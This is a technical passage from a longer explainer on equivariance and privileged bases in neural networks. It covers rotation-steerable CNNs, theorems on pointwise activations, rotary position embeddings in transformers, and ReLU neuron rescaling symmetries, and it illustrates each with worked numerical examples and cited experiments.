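| | Four responses | Sum | Alternating sum | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | (5, 2, 1, 0) | 8 | 4 | (4, 2) |
| After a quarter turn | (0, 5, 2, 1) | 8 | −4 | (−2, 4) |

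The sum stays the same, the alternating sum changes sign, and the pair rotates as a vector. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) shows that such a change of axes makes no difference to the convolutions, because the filters can compensate for it. The choice of axes matters only because of the nonlinearity.

ReLU commutes with the turn when applied to the four responses, but not when applied to the pair. Applying ReLU to (3, 1) and then turning the result gives (−1, 3), while turning first and then applying ReLU gives (0, 3). As with the 45-degree rotation in the first section, no other matrix applied after the ReLU can make the two orders agree, because the turn changes what ReLU discards.

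The nonlinearity must therefore act on the arrow's length and leave its direction alone. Weiler and Cesa write this as

σ(v) = η(|v|) v/|v|,

where η is a nonlinear function of the length. One version subtracts a learned threshold from the length and replaces a negative result with zero. With a threshold of 1, (3, 1) shrinks from length 3.16 to 2.16 and becomes (2.05, 0.68). The rotated arrow (−1, 3) becomes (−0.68, 2.05), which is the same result turned by 90 degrees. Another version, called a gate, multiplies the arrow by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from a feature unaffected by rotation.

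Of the two designs, only orientation channels have a privileged basis. ReLU makes the channel axes special, and rotating the image maps these axes onto one another. We can say that one channel detects edges rising to the right and the next detects edges rising upwards. With a rotating pair, we can rotate the two coordinates by any angle, because the length-based function commutes with the rotation and the surrounding filters can absorb it. Neither axis within the pair is therefore special.

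The pair as a whole is still special, however, because mixing numbers from two different pairs would change both pairs' lengths. Weiler and Cesa's networks also include features that a rotation leaves unchanged, and apply an ordinary pointwise function to each of them. These features have privileged axes, so one network can contain features with and without them.

### What a pointwise nonlinearity allows

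The failure of ReLU on rotating pairs is an instance of a general theorem. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, attribute the first version to Wood and Shawe-Taylor's *Representation theory and invariant neural networks* (1996), which covered finite groups and a narrower set of functions. The newer theorem covers any continuous function f that a layer applies to every coordinate, unless f is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line. It asks which groups of invertible matrices commute with f, with the same matrix acting before and after it. There are five cases:

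| Functions | Matrices that commute with all of them |
|---|---|
| All continuous functions | Permutations |
| Odd functions, where f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh | Permutations with sign changes |
| Functions linear on each side of zero, such as ReLU | Permutations with a positive factor for each coordinate |
| Functions with f(bx) = b f(x) for some fixed b > 1 | Permutations with powers of b as factors |
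| Odd functions with the same property | Permutations with powers of b as factors, and sign changes |

In every case, each row and column of the matrix has exactly one nonzero entry. To see why, suppose that a row of M had two nonzero entries, s and t. Assume that f(0) = 0 (if not, we can subtract the constant first). Take a vector with x/s and y/t in the two matching places and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by M first gives x + y in the chosen coordinate, so applying f then gives f(x + y). Applying f first and then M gives s f(x/s) + t f(y/t). These must be equal, so

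f(x + y) = s f(x/s) + t f(y/t).

Setting y = 0 shows that s f(x/s) = f(x), and setting x = 0 shows the same for t. The equation then becomes f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). A continuous function with this property is linear, which the theorem excludes. M can therefore only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a factor. f must satisfy f(tx) = t f(x) for every factor t, and solving for the functions that do gives the five cases.

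A rotation matrix preserves lengths, so its factors can only be 1 or −1. The only rotations that commute with ReLU are therefore permutations, while tanh also allows sign changes. A quarter turn takes (x, y) to (−y, x), which is a permutation with one sign change, so tanh commutes with it on a rotating pair. An eighth of a turn mixes the two coordinates, so neither ReLU nor tanh commutes with it.

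The restriction is severe for a network that must be exactly equivariant to rotation by every angle. The matrix is the identity when the angle is zero, and it must change smoothly as the angle increases. But one permutation can't change gradually into another, with or without sign changes, so the matrix must remain the identity. Pacini and colleagues conclude that the features of such a network can't respond to rotation at all.

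The theorem applies to finite lists of numbers, so for an image it constrains the channel values at one position. If rotation leaves those values unchanged, the filters must look the same in every direction. A network that takes the coordinates of points in three-dimensional space as input is restricted even more. The only linear map from a vector to a number that stays the same under every rotation is zero, so the first layer would discard its whole input. These results don't apply to length-based nonlinearities, which are not pointwise, or to networks that are only approximately equivariant.

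### Comparing the two designs

Weiler and Cesa compared 57 networks with about the same number of parameters, each trained on 12,000 handwritten digits and tested on 50,000. All the equivariant networks ended with a step that made the answer invariant. These are some of the error rates:

| Network | Rotated digits | Upright digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 2.87% | 0.91% |
| 4 orientation channels | 1.02% | 0.99% |
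| 8 orientation channels | 0.84% | 0.89% |
| 16 orientation channels | 0.82% | 0.95% |
| Rotating vectors, length threshold | 1.38% | 1.29% |
| Rotating vectors, best gated version | 1.01% | 1.03% |
| Filters identical in every direction | 5.21% | 3.98% |

On rotated digits, networks with eight or more orientation channels did better than any network that used only rotating vectors, even though rotating vectors are designed for every angle. The benefit of extra channels levelled off at around eight to twelve orientations. Among the rotating-vector networks, gates worked clearly better than thresholds. Networks whose filters look the same in every direction can keep ReLU-like functions, but they lose all information about direction and did worse than an ordinary network.

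Invariance can also hurt accuracy, since a network that ignores half turns has trouble telling a 6 from a 9. On upright digits, a network with no rotation built in had an error of 0.82%, while a similar network that was equivariant throughout, with sixteen orientations, had an error of 0.95%. Weiler and Cesa reduced the error to 0.75% by building rotation into only the early layers.

The figures come from small pictures and 2019 designs, so they don't settle which approach would do better elsewhere. A newer result supports using many orientations for at least one task. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, Navarro and Wilkinson (2026) trained networks to estimate how strongly, and in which direction, rod-like molecules line up in computer-generated pictures of liquid crystals. They built in between 4 and 256 rotations, and the error fell as the number increased.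 The networks consistently had lower errors than ordinary ones with roughly the same number of parameters, even when the ordinary networks trained on rotated copies of the pictures. Finer angles may have helped more here than they did for digits because the answer includes a direction. But the comparison was with ordinary networks, so it provides little evidence on whether orientation channels are better than rotating vectors.

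Neither design is exactly equivariant to every rotation of a pixel image. Weiler and Cesa note that only quarter turns and reflections map a square pixel grid onto itself. Other rotations need values between the pixels. Aliasing can also affect the filters, so Weiler and Cesa leave out patterns that vary too fast for the grid. Navarro and Wilkinson approximate each rotation by rearranging the pixels within a circular region. Their networks are equivariant to these rearrangements up to rounding error, but only approximately equivariant to true rotations.

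### Resizing

An ordinary convolution isn't equivariant to resizing either, because its filter has a fixed size. Suppose brightness rises along a row as 0, 2, 4, 6. A filter that subtracts each value's left neighbour responds with 2. Doubling the picture's size stretches the row to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the response falls to 1. An equivariant filter would keep the response at 2 and spread it over a wider area. A stretched copy of the filter, which subtracts the value two places to the left, gives 2.

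This suggests using copies of each filter at several sizes, just as group convolutions use several orientations. Cohen and Welling mention earlier scattering networks, built from wavelet filters, that convolve over changes of scale as well as shifts and rotations. But four quarter turns return a picture to where it started, while no number of doublings does. Suppose that copies of sizes 1, 2 and 4 give the responses (a, b, c). After we double the picture, the size-2 copy gives a and the size-4 copy gives b. Only a size-8 copy would give c, and the size-1 copy now responds to detail that no channel covered before. Any finite list of sizes has this problem at its ends.

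Except at the ends of the range of scales, resizing moves values from one channel to another without changing them. As with orientation channels, a pointwise function such as ReLU is therefore allowed, and it gives the channel axes the same special role.

Shrinking an image on a pixel grid can also lose information. If we halve a row by averaging pairs of pixels, (8, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 8, 0, 8) both become (4, 4). Enlarging that gives (4, 4, 4, 4), so we can't tell which row we started with. The difference filter responds strongly to either original row but gives zero on the shrunken one. To match the original response, we would need a filter half the size, which would need values between pixels that the grid doesn't have. A quarter turn, by contrast, only rearranges the pixels, and three more restore the original image.

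Enlarging an image also loses information, because a frame of fixed size cuts off the outer parts. A network can therefore be approximately equivariant to resizing for patterns that are neither too fine for the grid nor too large for the frame, but it cannot be exactly equivariant for all images.

### Rotated and resized copies in a trained network

Training can produce rotated copies of a filter even when the architecture doesn't require them. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found ten neurons that detect curves in different orientations in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier trained on ImageNet. As an image that activates one of these neurons is rotated, the others respond in turn, so the rotation approximately permutes their activations. Edge and line detectors also come in rotated sets. Rotated copies are less common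 in the middle layers, but many features there come in mirror-image pairs.

The weights in InceptionV1 show the same pattern. If T replaces each neuron with its rotated counterpart, the weights from neuron a to neuron b, rotated by the same angle, approximately equal those from T(a) to T(b). For example, a curve detector in one layer excites the detector for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation. A group convolution would make the match exact. Some sets of neurons in InceptionV1 are also missing rotated copies. Olah and colleagues chose some of their examples because the weights were especially clean, so other neurons may fit the pattern less well.

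To compare the learned copies with built-in ones, they trained another network in which half of the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. It developed similar detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. Its accuracy was very poor, which they attributed to a lack of tuning. The experiment therefore shows that the same features can arise under both designs, but not that building in rotated copies improves the network.

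The theorem on pointwise functions helps explain why the copies are on separate neurons. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so if rotating the image changes a layer's activations by a rotation matrix that commutes with ReLU, that matrix must be a permutation. But a trained network need not be equivariant, and Olah and colleagues point out that a network could be equivariant without having transformed copies of neurons. They also looked for copies by examining individual neurons, which would miss a feature spread over many of them. The curve detectors are good evidence that some features line up with the neuron axes, but they don't show what share of the features do.

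Networks also commonly have copies of the same detector at different sizes, but usually in different layers. InceptionV1 has small circle detectors in earlier layers and large ones in later layers, both built by combining curve detectors of the matching size in a similar pattern. Enlarging a circle therefore tends to move the response from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in another. No permutation or other change of basis within a single layer can describe that move.

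## Shifting the position of words in a text

The tokens of a text, which are words or pieces of words, form a sequence, so they can only move earlier or later. A transformer passes information between them through attention heads. Each head multiplies the activation vector xᵢ of token i by three learned matrices, giving a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The score between token i and an earlier token j is the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head averages the values using these weights. It then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds it to the residual stream.

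This formula does not include position. In the first layer, two copies of the same word have the same key, so they get the same score at any distance. A language model needs to know the order of the words, but mostly relative to one another. If position affects scores only through the distance between two tokens, the model can learn once, for all positions, that an adjective usually describes the noun just after it, much as a convolution uses one filter everywhere.

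The original transformer added a vector of sines and cosines to each word's vector to mark its position. Shifting the text rotates pairs of coordinates in the position vectors but not in the word vectors, so the attention scores can change. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) notes that this encoding doesn't enforce full translation equivariance.

### Rotary position embedding

Su and colleagues introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE, in 2021, and many large language models now use it. It rotates the queries and keys instead of adding anything to them. For a single pair of coordinates, the head rotates a query at position i by the angle iθ and a key at position j by jθ. If R(a) is a rotation by the angle a, the score is

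(R(iθ)q) · (R(jθ)k) = q · R((j − i)θ)k.

Turning both vectors back by iθ doesn't change their dot product, so only the difference j − i remains. Here is the result for q = k = (1, 0) and 30 degrees per position:

| Positions of query and key | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 12 and 14 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 2 and 5 | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0 |

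Shifting the input rotates the activation vectors. Moving both tokens ten places along rotates both vectors by 300 degrees, and their dot product stays the same because they rotate together. Each pair of coordinates behaves like an arrow in a steerable image network, except that it rotates when the text shifts rather than when an image rotates.

As with those arrows, an operation that treats the two coordinates differently spoils the result. If the head used only the first coordinate of each rotated vector, the score would be −0.25 for positions 2 and 4 but 0.5 for positions 12 and 14. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) notes more generally that an arbitrary linear map applied after RoPE usually breaks the dependence on distance alone. The softmax doesn't break it because it acts on the scores, after the dot product.

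A real head has many pairs, each with its own speed, and adds up their scores. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard choice, in which pair n of a head with d coordinates turns by 10,000^(−2(n−1)/d) radians per token. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian, or 57 degrees, and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that pair each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half, rather than with a neighbour.

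### Which changes of basis leave the scores alone

Without RoPE, we can multiply every query by any invertible matrix Λ and every key by its inverse transpose, Λ⁻ᵀ. The score becomes qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk, which is still q · k. For example, we can triple one coordinate of the queries and divide the same coordinate of the keys by three. W_Q and W_K can absorb these changes, so the query and key coordinates have no privileged basis. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) points out that sine and cosine encodings preserve this freedom, because they only change the head's input.

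RoPE inserts a rotation between the query and the key. Let R(τ) now stand for the matrix that rotates every pair by its own angle for a distance of τ tokens. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which changes of basis survive. If we change q to Λq and k to Λ′k, every score stays the same only if

ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every distance τ.

At distance zero, R is the identity, so Λ′ must be Λ⁻ᵀ as before. Substituting this gives R(τ)Λ′ = Λ′R(τ), so the change of basis must commute with RoPE's rotations, just as it had to commute with ReLU in the earlier test.

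We can divide Λ′ into 2 × 2 blocks, each mapping one coordinate plane to another. A block B from plane b to plane a must satisfy R(θₐ)B = BR(θ_b), where θₐ and θ_b are the angles by which planes a and b rotate per token.

- If B is invertible, then R(θₐ) = BR(θ_b)B⁻¹. Two matrices related in this way have the same trace, so 2cos θₐ = 2cos θ_b. RoPE's angles all lie between 0 and 1 radian, so the two angles must be equal.
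- If B is neither invertible nor zero, its outputs fill a line, and R(θₐ) would have to map that line onto itself. No rotation by an angle between 0 and 180 degrees does so.

B must therefore be zero whenever the two frequencies differ, so the planes cannot mix. Within a plane, the matrices that commute with the rotation are rotations multiplied by a positive number. A reflection does not commute with it because a reflection reverses the direction of turning.

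RoPE therefore makes the planes special but not the axes inside them. ReLU, by contrast, singles out each neuron's axis. Its neurons can be reordered, but RoPE's planes can't, because they turn at different speeds. For a head with 256 coordinates, the change of basis has 65,536 free numbers without RoPE and only 256 with it. Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from reordering the heads, no other change to the queries and keys leaves the output of a RoPE attention layer the same, provided that the weight matrices have full rank and the heads differ from one another. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so they still allow any invertible change of basis if W_O compensates.

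The designer chooses which planes the encoding rotates. *A Circular Argument* (2025) proves that an encoding built from a single learned rotation, in any planes, is equivalent to RoPE with learned frequencies in another basis. The rotation singles out individual planes only if their frequencies differ, because some mixtures of two planes with the same frequency commute with it. Coordinates that don't rotate can be mixed with one another in any invertible way without affecting the rotation.

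The remaining freedom can make common measurements misleading. Suppose two keys are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), where the first two coordinates form one plane and the last two another. Their cosine similarity is 0. If we triple the first plane's coordinates in the keys and divide them by three in the queries, every attention score stays the same, but the cosine similarity becomes 0.8. Yao and colleagues apply this criticism to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, so two versions of a model that compute the same function could discard different keys. They suggest instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other.

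### How trained models use the planes

Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, on ten quotations from Shakespeare. Both were much longer in the slow planes than in the fast ones, while the value vectors showed no such pattern. Query length alone would be weak evidence, because shrinking the queries in a plane and enlarging the keys to match leaves the scores unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change the product of the two lengths, which was also larger in the slow planes. However, the product is only an upper limit on how much a plane contributes to a score, because the contribution also depends on the angle between the query and the key.

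The exceptions were mostly in the first and last layers, where some heads relied on the fastest planes. One head in the first layer attended to the current token and another to the previous one, whatever the words were. RoPE makes such patterns easy to produce. For example, if every key is (1, 0) in a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, and every query is the same vector turned back by 1 radian, the score is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with no position encoding can't produce such a pattern, because repeated tokens would all get the same score.

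With RoPE, attention scores fade with distance if the query and key start out aligned. But for any query and any chosen distance, one can construct a key whose score is highest at that distance. This counts against a common explanation that RoPE works because scores fade with distance.

Slow planes suit heads that look for particular content. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a thousand tokens turn a key by less than 6 degrees, which barely affects the score. But about 31,000 tokens turn it by 180 degrees and reverse the sign of the plane's contribution. Barbero and colleagues therefore tried leaving the slowest planes unrotated. They trained models of 2 billion parameters and measured perplexity on two datasets, where a lower number means better predictions:

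| Position encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE without the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| RoPE without the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Dropping the slowest quarter of the rotations did no harm, but the improvement on the second dataset was tiny. On the first dataset, dropping the fastest quarter also helped slightly. The texts were at most about 8,000 tokens long, too short for the slowest rotations to reach a large angle. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model doesn't need these rotations than that they do damage.

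Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, looked for single coordinates more than five times as large as the average for their head. They found these concentrated in the queries and keys, mainly in the slow planes and at similar places in different heads, but not in the values. The pattern appeared in all nine families of RoPE models they list, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and in none of the four without RoPE, such as GPT-2 and OPT. Because the comparison is between released models, other differences in design or training may have contributed. The large coordinates also came in two matching clusters, one in each half of the vector, as expected if both coordinates of a plane tend to be large together.

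To find out what the large values do, Jin and colleagues replaced them with the average value while the model read its prompt. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 4.0%, while its accuracy on facts about cities fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. Replacing other values had almost no effect. They conclude that the large values matter mainly for using information in the prompt, rather than for recalling facts learned in training. But accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell to 11%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have stopped giving usable answers, which would make the result harder to interpret. Replacing other values is also a weak control, because it changes the vectors much less.

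Later papers examine the uneven use of the planes. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) argues that RoPE may waste coordinates in heads that retrieve distant information. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation* treats the unevenness as a reason not to adjust all coordinates the same way when adapting a trained model to a new task.

### Breaking the spare freedom on purpose

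A change of basis that has no effect on the scores can still affect training. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, consider heads without RoPE, where one can rotate the queries and keys together, or the values and output weights together. In the small GPT-2 model they studied, these rotations have 580,608 degrees of freedom, about 0.5% of the number of parameters. Some optimisers can move the parameters partly along these rotations, which doesn't reduce the error. The problem is worst for energy-conserving descent (ECD), which moves the parameters like a body without friction, so motion in a useless direction leaves less speed for the useful ones.

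To fix this, they add a random vector, or bias, to every query and another to every value. They draw new vectors for each training batch and never train them, and the finished model uses the average of each. A trained bias could rotate along with the weights, which would restore the freedom to rotate. A single fixed bias would still allow rotations around its own direction, so the random variation is needed. A bias on the keys would have no effect, because it would add the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output.

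They trained models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. The table shows the best prediction error from two runs, where lower is better:

| Optimiser | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The first three optimisers at least approximately respect the rotations, and all three improved. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, does not respect them because it handles each weight separately, and it got worse. The size of ECD's gain also depended on the activation function. These models used a version of ReLU with learned slopes. With GELU, the smooth function more commonly used in GPT-2, the biases reduced ECD's error by only 0.03, from 3.17, which was already lower than any error in the table. On a small set of logic puzzles, the average gain across twelve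 ECD comparisons was 4.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The clearest result is that the trained models used the new preferred direction. A query bias b multiplies a token's attention weight by e^(k·b) before the weights are normalised, where k is the token's key, so a head can favour a class of tokens by pointing their keys along b. The tokens best aligned with the bias had an average cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.49 in models trained without a bias. In one head, these tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", while fragments such as "oll" and "rim" pointed the opposite way. All twelve ECD models with biases favoured words that begin sentences. The designers created a privileged direction and the features lined up with it, although the runs were small and few.

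The models used learned position vectors rather than RoPE, so the benefit might differ in a current language model. RoPE already removes most of the freedom in the queries and keys, but it leaves the values free. In the ECD runs without biases, the values and output weights accounted for far more of the wasted rotation than the queries and keys did.

### The start of the text

RoPE's attention scores depend on position only through the distance between words, but the model's output can still depend on where a phrase appears. If we add ten to every position number and change nothing else, every score in every layer stays the same, and so does the output. Moving a phrase later in a document can change the output because other words now come before it, just as moving a camera brings new content into the photograph.

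Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask can reveal absolute position even when the attention scores contain no position information. If a head gives every visible token the same score, and the first token has the value 1 while all the others have 0, the head's output is 1/4 at the fourth token and 1/14 at the fourteenth. Later layers can use this output to compute each token's distance from the start. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that transformers without any position encoding can in principle recover absolute position through the mask. They doubt the proof's practical relevance because it relies on a theorem about what sufficiently large networks can approximate.

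Many models also place a special token at the start of every text, and some heads attend to it by default. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. When a phrase moves later in the text, it is farther from the start token and more tokens come before it. In the first layer, the scores between the phrase's own tokens stay the same, but the softmax divides attention among more tokens, so the head's output changes. The next layer computes its queries and keys from that output, so from the second layer on, the scores within the phrase can change too.

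## Rotating and rescaling the neurons of a ReLU layer

Moving or turning an input changes a network's activation vectors indirectly. Multiplying those vectors by a matrix changes them directly, and the test at the end of the first section shows whether the next layer's weights can cancel the change. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, collect the matrices that pass this test into a group:

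G_σ = {A : there is a B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x}.

A and B are invertible matrices, and σ acts on each coordinate separately. B can differ from A, but Pacini and colleagues' theorem on pointwise functions requires the same matrix on both sides.

### What each activation function allows

The first section showed that no later matrix can make up for a 45-degree rotation before ReLU. The same is true whenever A mixes two neurons. Suppose the first coordinate after A and ReLU is ReLU(ax₁ + cx₂), with a and c both nonzero. If B exists, this must equal b₁ReLU(x₁) + b₂ReLU(x₂) for all x₁ and x₂. As x₁ increases slightly from 1, the sum changes at the rate b₁, whatever x₂ is. But ReLU(ax₁ + cx₂) changes at the rate a if ax₁ + cx₂ is positive and stays at 0 if it is negative, and we can choose x₂ to get either case. Since b₁ can't be both a and 0, each row of A can have only one nonzero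 entry.

Because A is invertible, these entries must also lie in different columns, so A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a number. These numbers must be positive. If one were −1, for example, an input of −1 would give ReLU(1) = 1, but B would have to produce this 1 from ReLU(−1) = 0.

Godfrey and colleagues prove the first part, that A can only reorder and multiply, for any activation function that is neither constant nor linear and has a slope at all but finitely many points. The permitted multipliers depend on the function:

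| Activation function | Allowed A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(x) = x | Any invertible matrix | A |
| Sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Reordering | A |
| GELU | Reordering | A |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Reordering, with a positive factor for each neuron | A |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to e^(−x²/2) | Reordering, with sign changes | A without the signs |
| Power, σ(x) = xᵈ with d above 1 | Reordering, with any nonzero factor for each neuron | A with each entry raised to the power d |

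Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. The last two rows show why B may need to differ from A. If the activation function squares each value, doubling a neuron's input quadruples its output, and changing the input's sign has no effect on the output.

GELU resembles ReLU, but scaling its input doesn't scale its output by exactly the same factor. Tripling an input of 1 gives an output of 3.00, while tripling the output instead gives 2.52. At an input of 10 the two results are almost the same, since GELU approaches ReLU for large values. Rescaling a GELU neuron is therefore a reasonable approximation if its inputs are mostly far from zero, and a poor one otherwise.

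### Multiplying one neuron by three

Consider a neuron with incoming weights (1, −1), a bias of 1 and one outgoing weight of 6. If we triple its incoming weights and bias, and divide its outgoing weight by three, the next layer receives the same values as before:

| | Original, input (4, 2) | Tripled, input (4, 2) | Original, input (1, 4) | Tripled, input (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 3 | 9 | −2 | −6 |
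| After ReLU | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed to the next layer | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A factor of −3 would turn the values before ReLU from 3 and −2 into −9 and 6. The neuron would then respond only to the second input, and no outgoing weight could undo that. With a sigmoid, even a factor of 3 can't be undone, because it changes the outputs from 0.95 and 0.12 to 1.00 and 0.002. The first rises by 5% while the second falls nearly to zero, so dividing the outgoing weight by a single number can't compensate for both.

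ReLU therefore fixes the axes but not the unit of length along them, since rescaling a neuron can move a point on its axis from 3 to 9. Godfrey and colleagues express this with rays, half-lines that start at the origin. The allowed matrices for ReLU are exactly those that map the positive half-axes onto one another. Conversely, if every allowed matrix maps some finite set of rays onto itself, each of those rays must be a positive or negative half-axis. For example, tripling the first neuron moves the ray through (1, 1) to the ray through (3, 1), and every other factor moves it to a different ray, so no such finite set can contain it.

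A neuron with the value 9 doesn't necessarily respond more strongly than one with the value 3, because rescaling them could reverse the order. But a researcher who looks for the inputs that activate a neuron most will find the same ones after the neuron is rescaled by any positive number.

Training can make some scales more likely than others. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises the sum of the squared weights. The squares of the example's three weights, excluding the bias, sum to 38 before rescaling and 22 after, although the network computes the same function. The sum is smallest, at about 17, when the factor is about 2.1. Godfrey and colleagues list this effect as a limitation of their analysis, which considers only the architecture.

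Other parts of the network also affect which reorderings and rescalings leave its output unchanged. If batch normalisation comes just before ReLU, tripling a neuron's incoming weights has no effect, because the normalisation divides the factor out. Residual connections, which add a layer's output to an earlier activation vector, restrict the choice more. If the two values for one neuron are 2 and 5, their sum is 7. Tripling both gives 21, which the next layer can correct by dividing by 3, but tripling only the second gives 17. All the layers joined by residual connections must therefore use the same reordering and factors.

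### Retraining after a change of basis

Godfrey and colleagues tested these predictions on the Myrtle CNN, a small five-layer convolutional network that reached about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They left out batch normalisation to stay close to the theory. At one layer, they multiplied the channel values just before ReLU by a random matrix. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data), as many as in the original training. The loss of accuracy is the "rotation penalty".

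The experiment used two kinds of matrix. One reordered the channels at random and multiplied each by a random positive number, and the other was a random orthogonal matrix. Over ten repetitions, the first kind led to significantly smaller penalties. In theory, its penalty should be zero, since the next layer can cancel the change exactly, but training may not find the exact solution.

The experiment by Brown and colleagues described in the first section, in which retraining could not undo random rotations, did not include such a comparison with a permitted change. Scrambling a layer, freezing it and retraining the rest might do harm for reasons unrelated to axes. Reordering and rescaling did less harm, which makes this less likely, because the later layers had to adapt to a scrambled input in that case too.

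### Joining two trained networks

The allowed changes might also explain why networks trained from different random starting points have different activations. To test this, Godfrey and colleagues used stitching, which connects the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. Both networks stay frozen, and only the connecting layer is trained. They define the stitching penalty as

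(accuracy of network 1 + accuracy of network 2)/2 − accuracy of the joined network.

If two networks differed only by the reordering and positive scaling of their neurons, a connecting layer restricted to those operations could reduce the penalty to zero. Finding the right order is difficult because gradient descent needs small steps, and one order can't change gradually into another. The order was therefore found by training a matrix of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, which is a blend of several orders, and then replacing it with the closest single order.

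They compared three kinds of connecting layer on 32 pairs of Myrtle CNNs with an average accuracy of 91.3%. The parameter counts below are for a layer with 512 channels, the widest in the network.

| Connecting layer | Adjustable numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any linear map | 262,144 | Nearly the original accuracy |
| Reordering and positive scaling | 512, plus the choice of order | Less than about 10% accuracy lost at all but one layer |
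| Linear map of rank 1 | 1,023 | Significantly larger losses |

A rank-1 map has more parameters than the scaling factors do but did worse, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the success of reordering and scaling. Rank 1 is a weak baseline, however, because it reduces all 512 channels to one number at each position and can output only multiples of a single pattern. Maps of somewhat higher rank also lost more accuracy than reordering and scaling did in this network.

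A loss of under 10 points is small for such a restricted connection, but the original networks made errors on only 8.7% of the pictures, so losing the full 10 points would more than double their error rate. The general linear map did much better, which suggests that many features represented by a single neuron in one network are spread over several neurons in the other. Reordering and scaling explain a substantial part of the difference between two networks, but far from all.

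The results also depended on the architecture. ResNet20, a narrower network with residual connections, had larger penalties, especially inside the residual blocks. Vision transformers had large penalties when the connecting layer could only reorder and scale neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the transformers at the ends of blocks, where there is no activation function, so the theory does not predict that their features will match neuron by neuron.

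In another test, they trained ResNet20 with leaky ReLU and varied the multiplier for negative values. The theory predicts that the allowed changes stay the same until the multiplier reaches exactly 1, when the function becomes the identity. The penalties were similar for small multipliers, as predicted. But accuracy fell from about 89% to 73% at a multiplier of 0.9 and to 42% at 1, so a comparison near 1 provides little evidence.

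### Privileged and convergent bases

A basis is convergent if separate training runs put the same features on its axes, though possibly in a different order. A privileged basis need not be convergent. The rotation penalties are evidence that a ReLU layer's basis is privileged, but the stitching results suggest that it is not fully convergent.

To measure convergence directly, Brown and colleagues recorded the activations of two networks for the same inputs and found the one-to-one pairing of their neurons with the highest total correlation. The average correlation would be 1 if the two networks differed only in the order of their neurons. In ResNet20 networks up to 32 times the normal width, it stayed far from 1, the poor match mentioned in the first section. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones, so training did not bring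 the neurons closer to a common set of features.

This result appears to conflict with research on linear mode connectivity, in which researchers reorder one network's neurons to match another's and then gradually blend the two sets of weights. If the two networks had the same neurons, the blended networks should also perform well. For very wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the error rises by less than 2 percentage points during the blending, which might suggest that wide networks converge on the same neurons.

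Brown and colleagues give a different explanation. They found that in wider networks, blending also worked better without reordering the neurons, and averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage. A random network has no learned features to match, so this improvement must come from something else, such as a greater tolerance of noise. Successful blending is therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same neurons.

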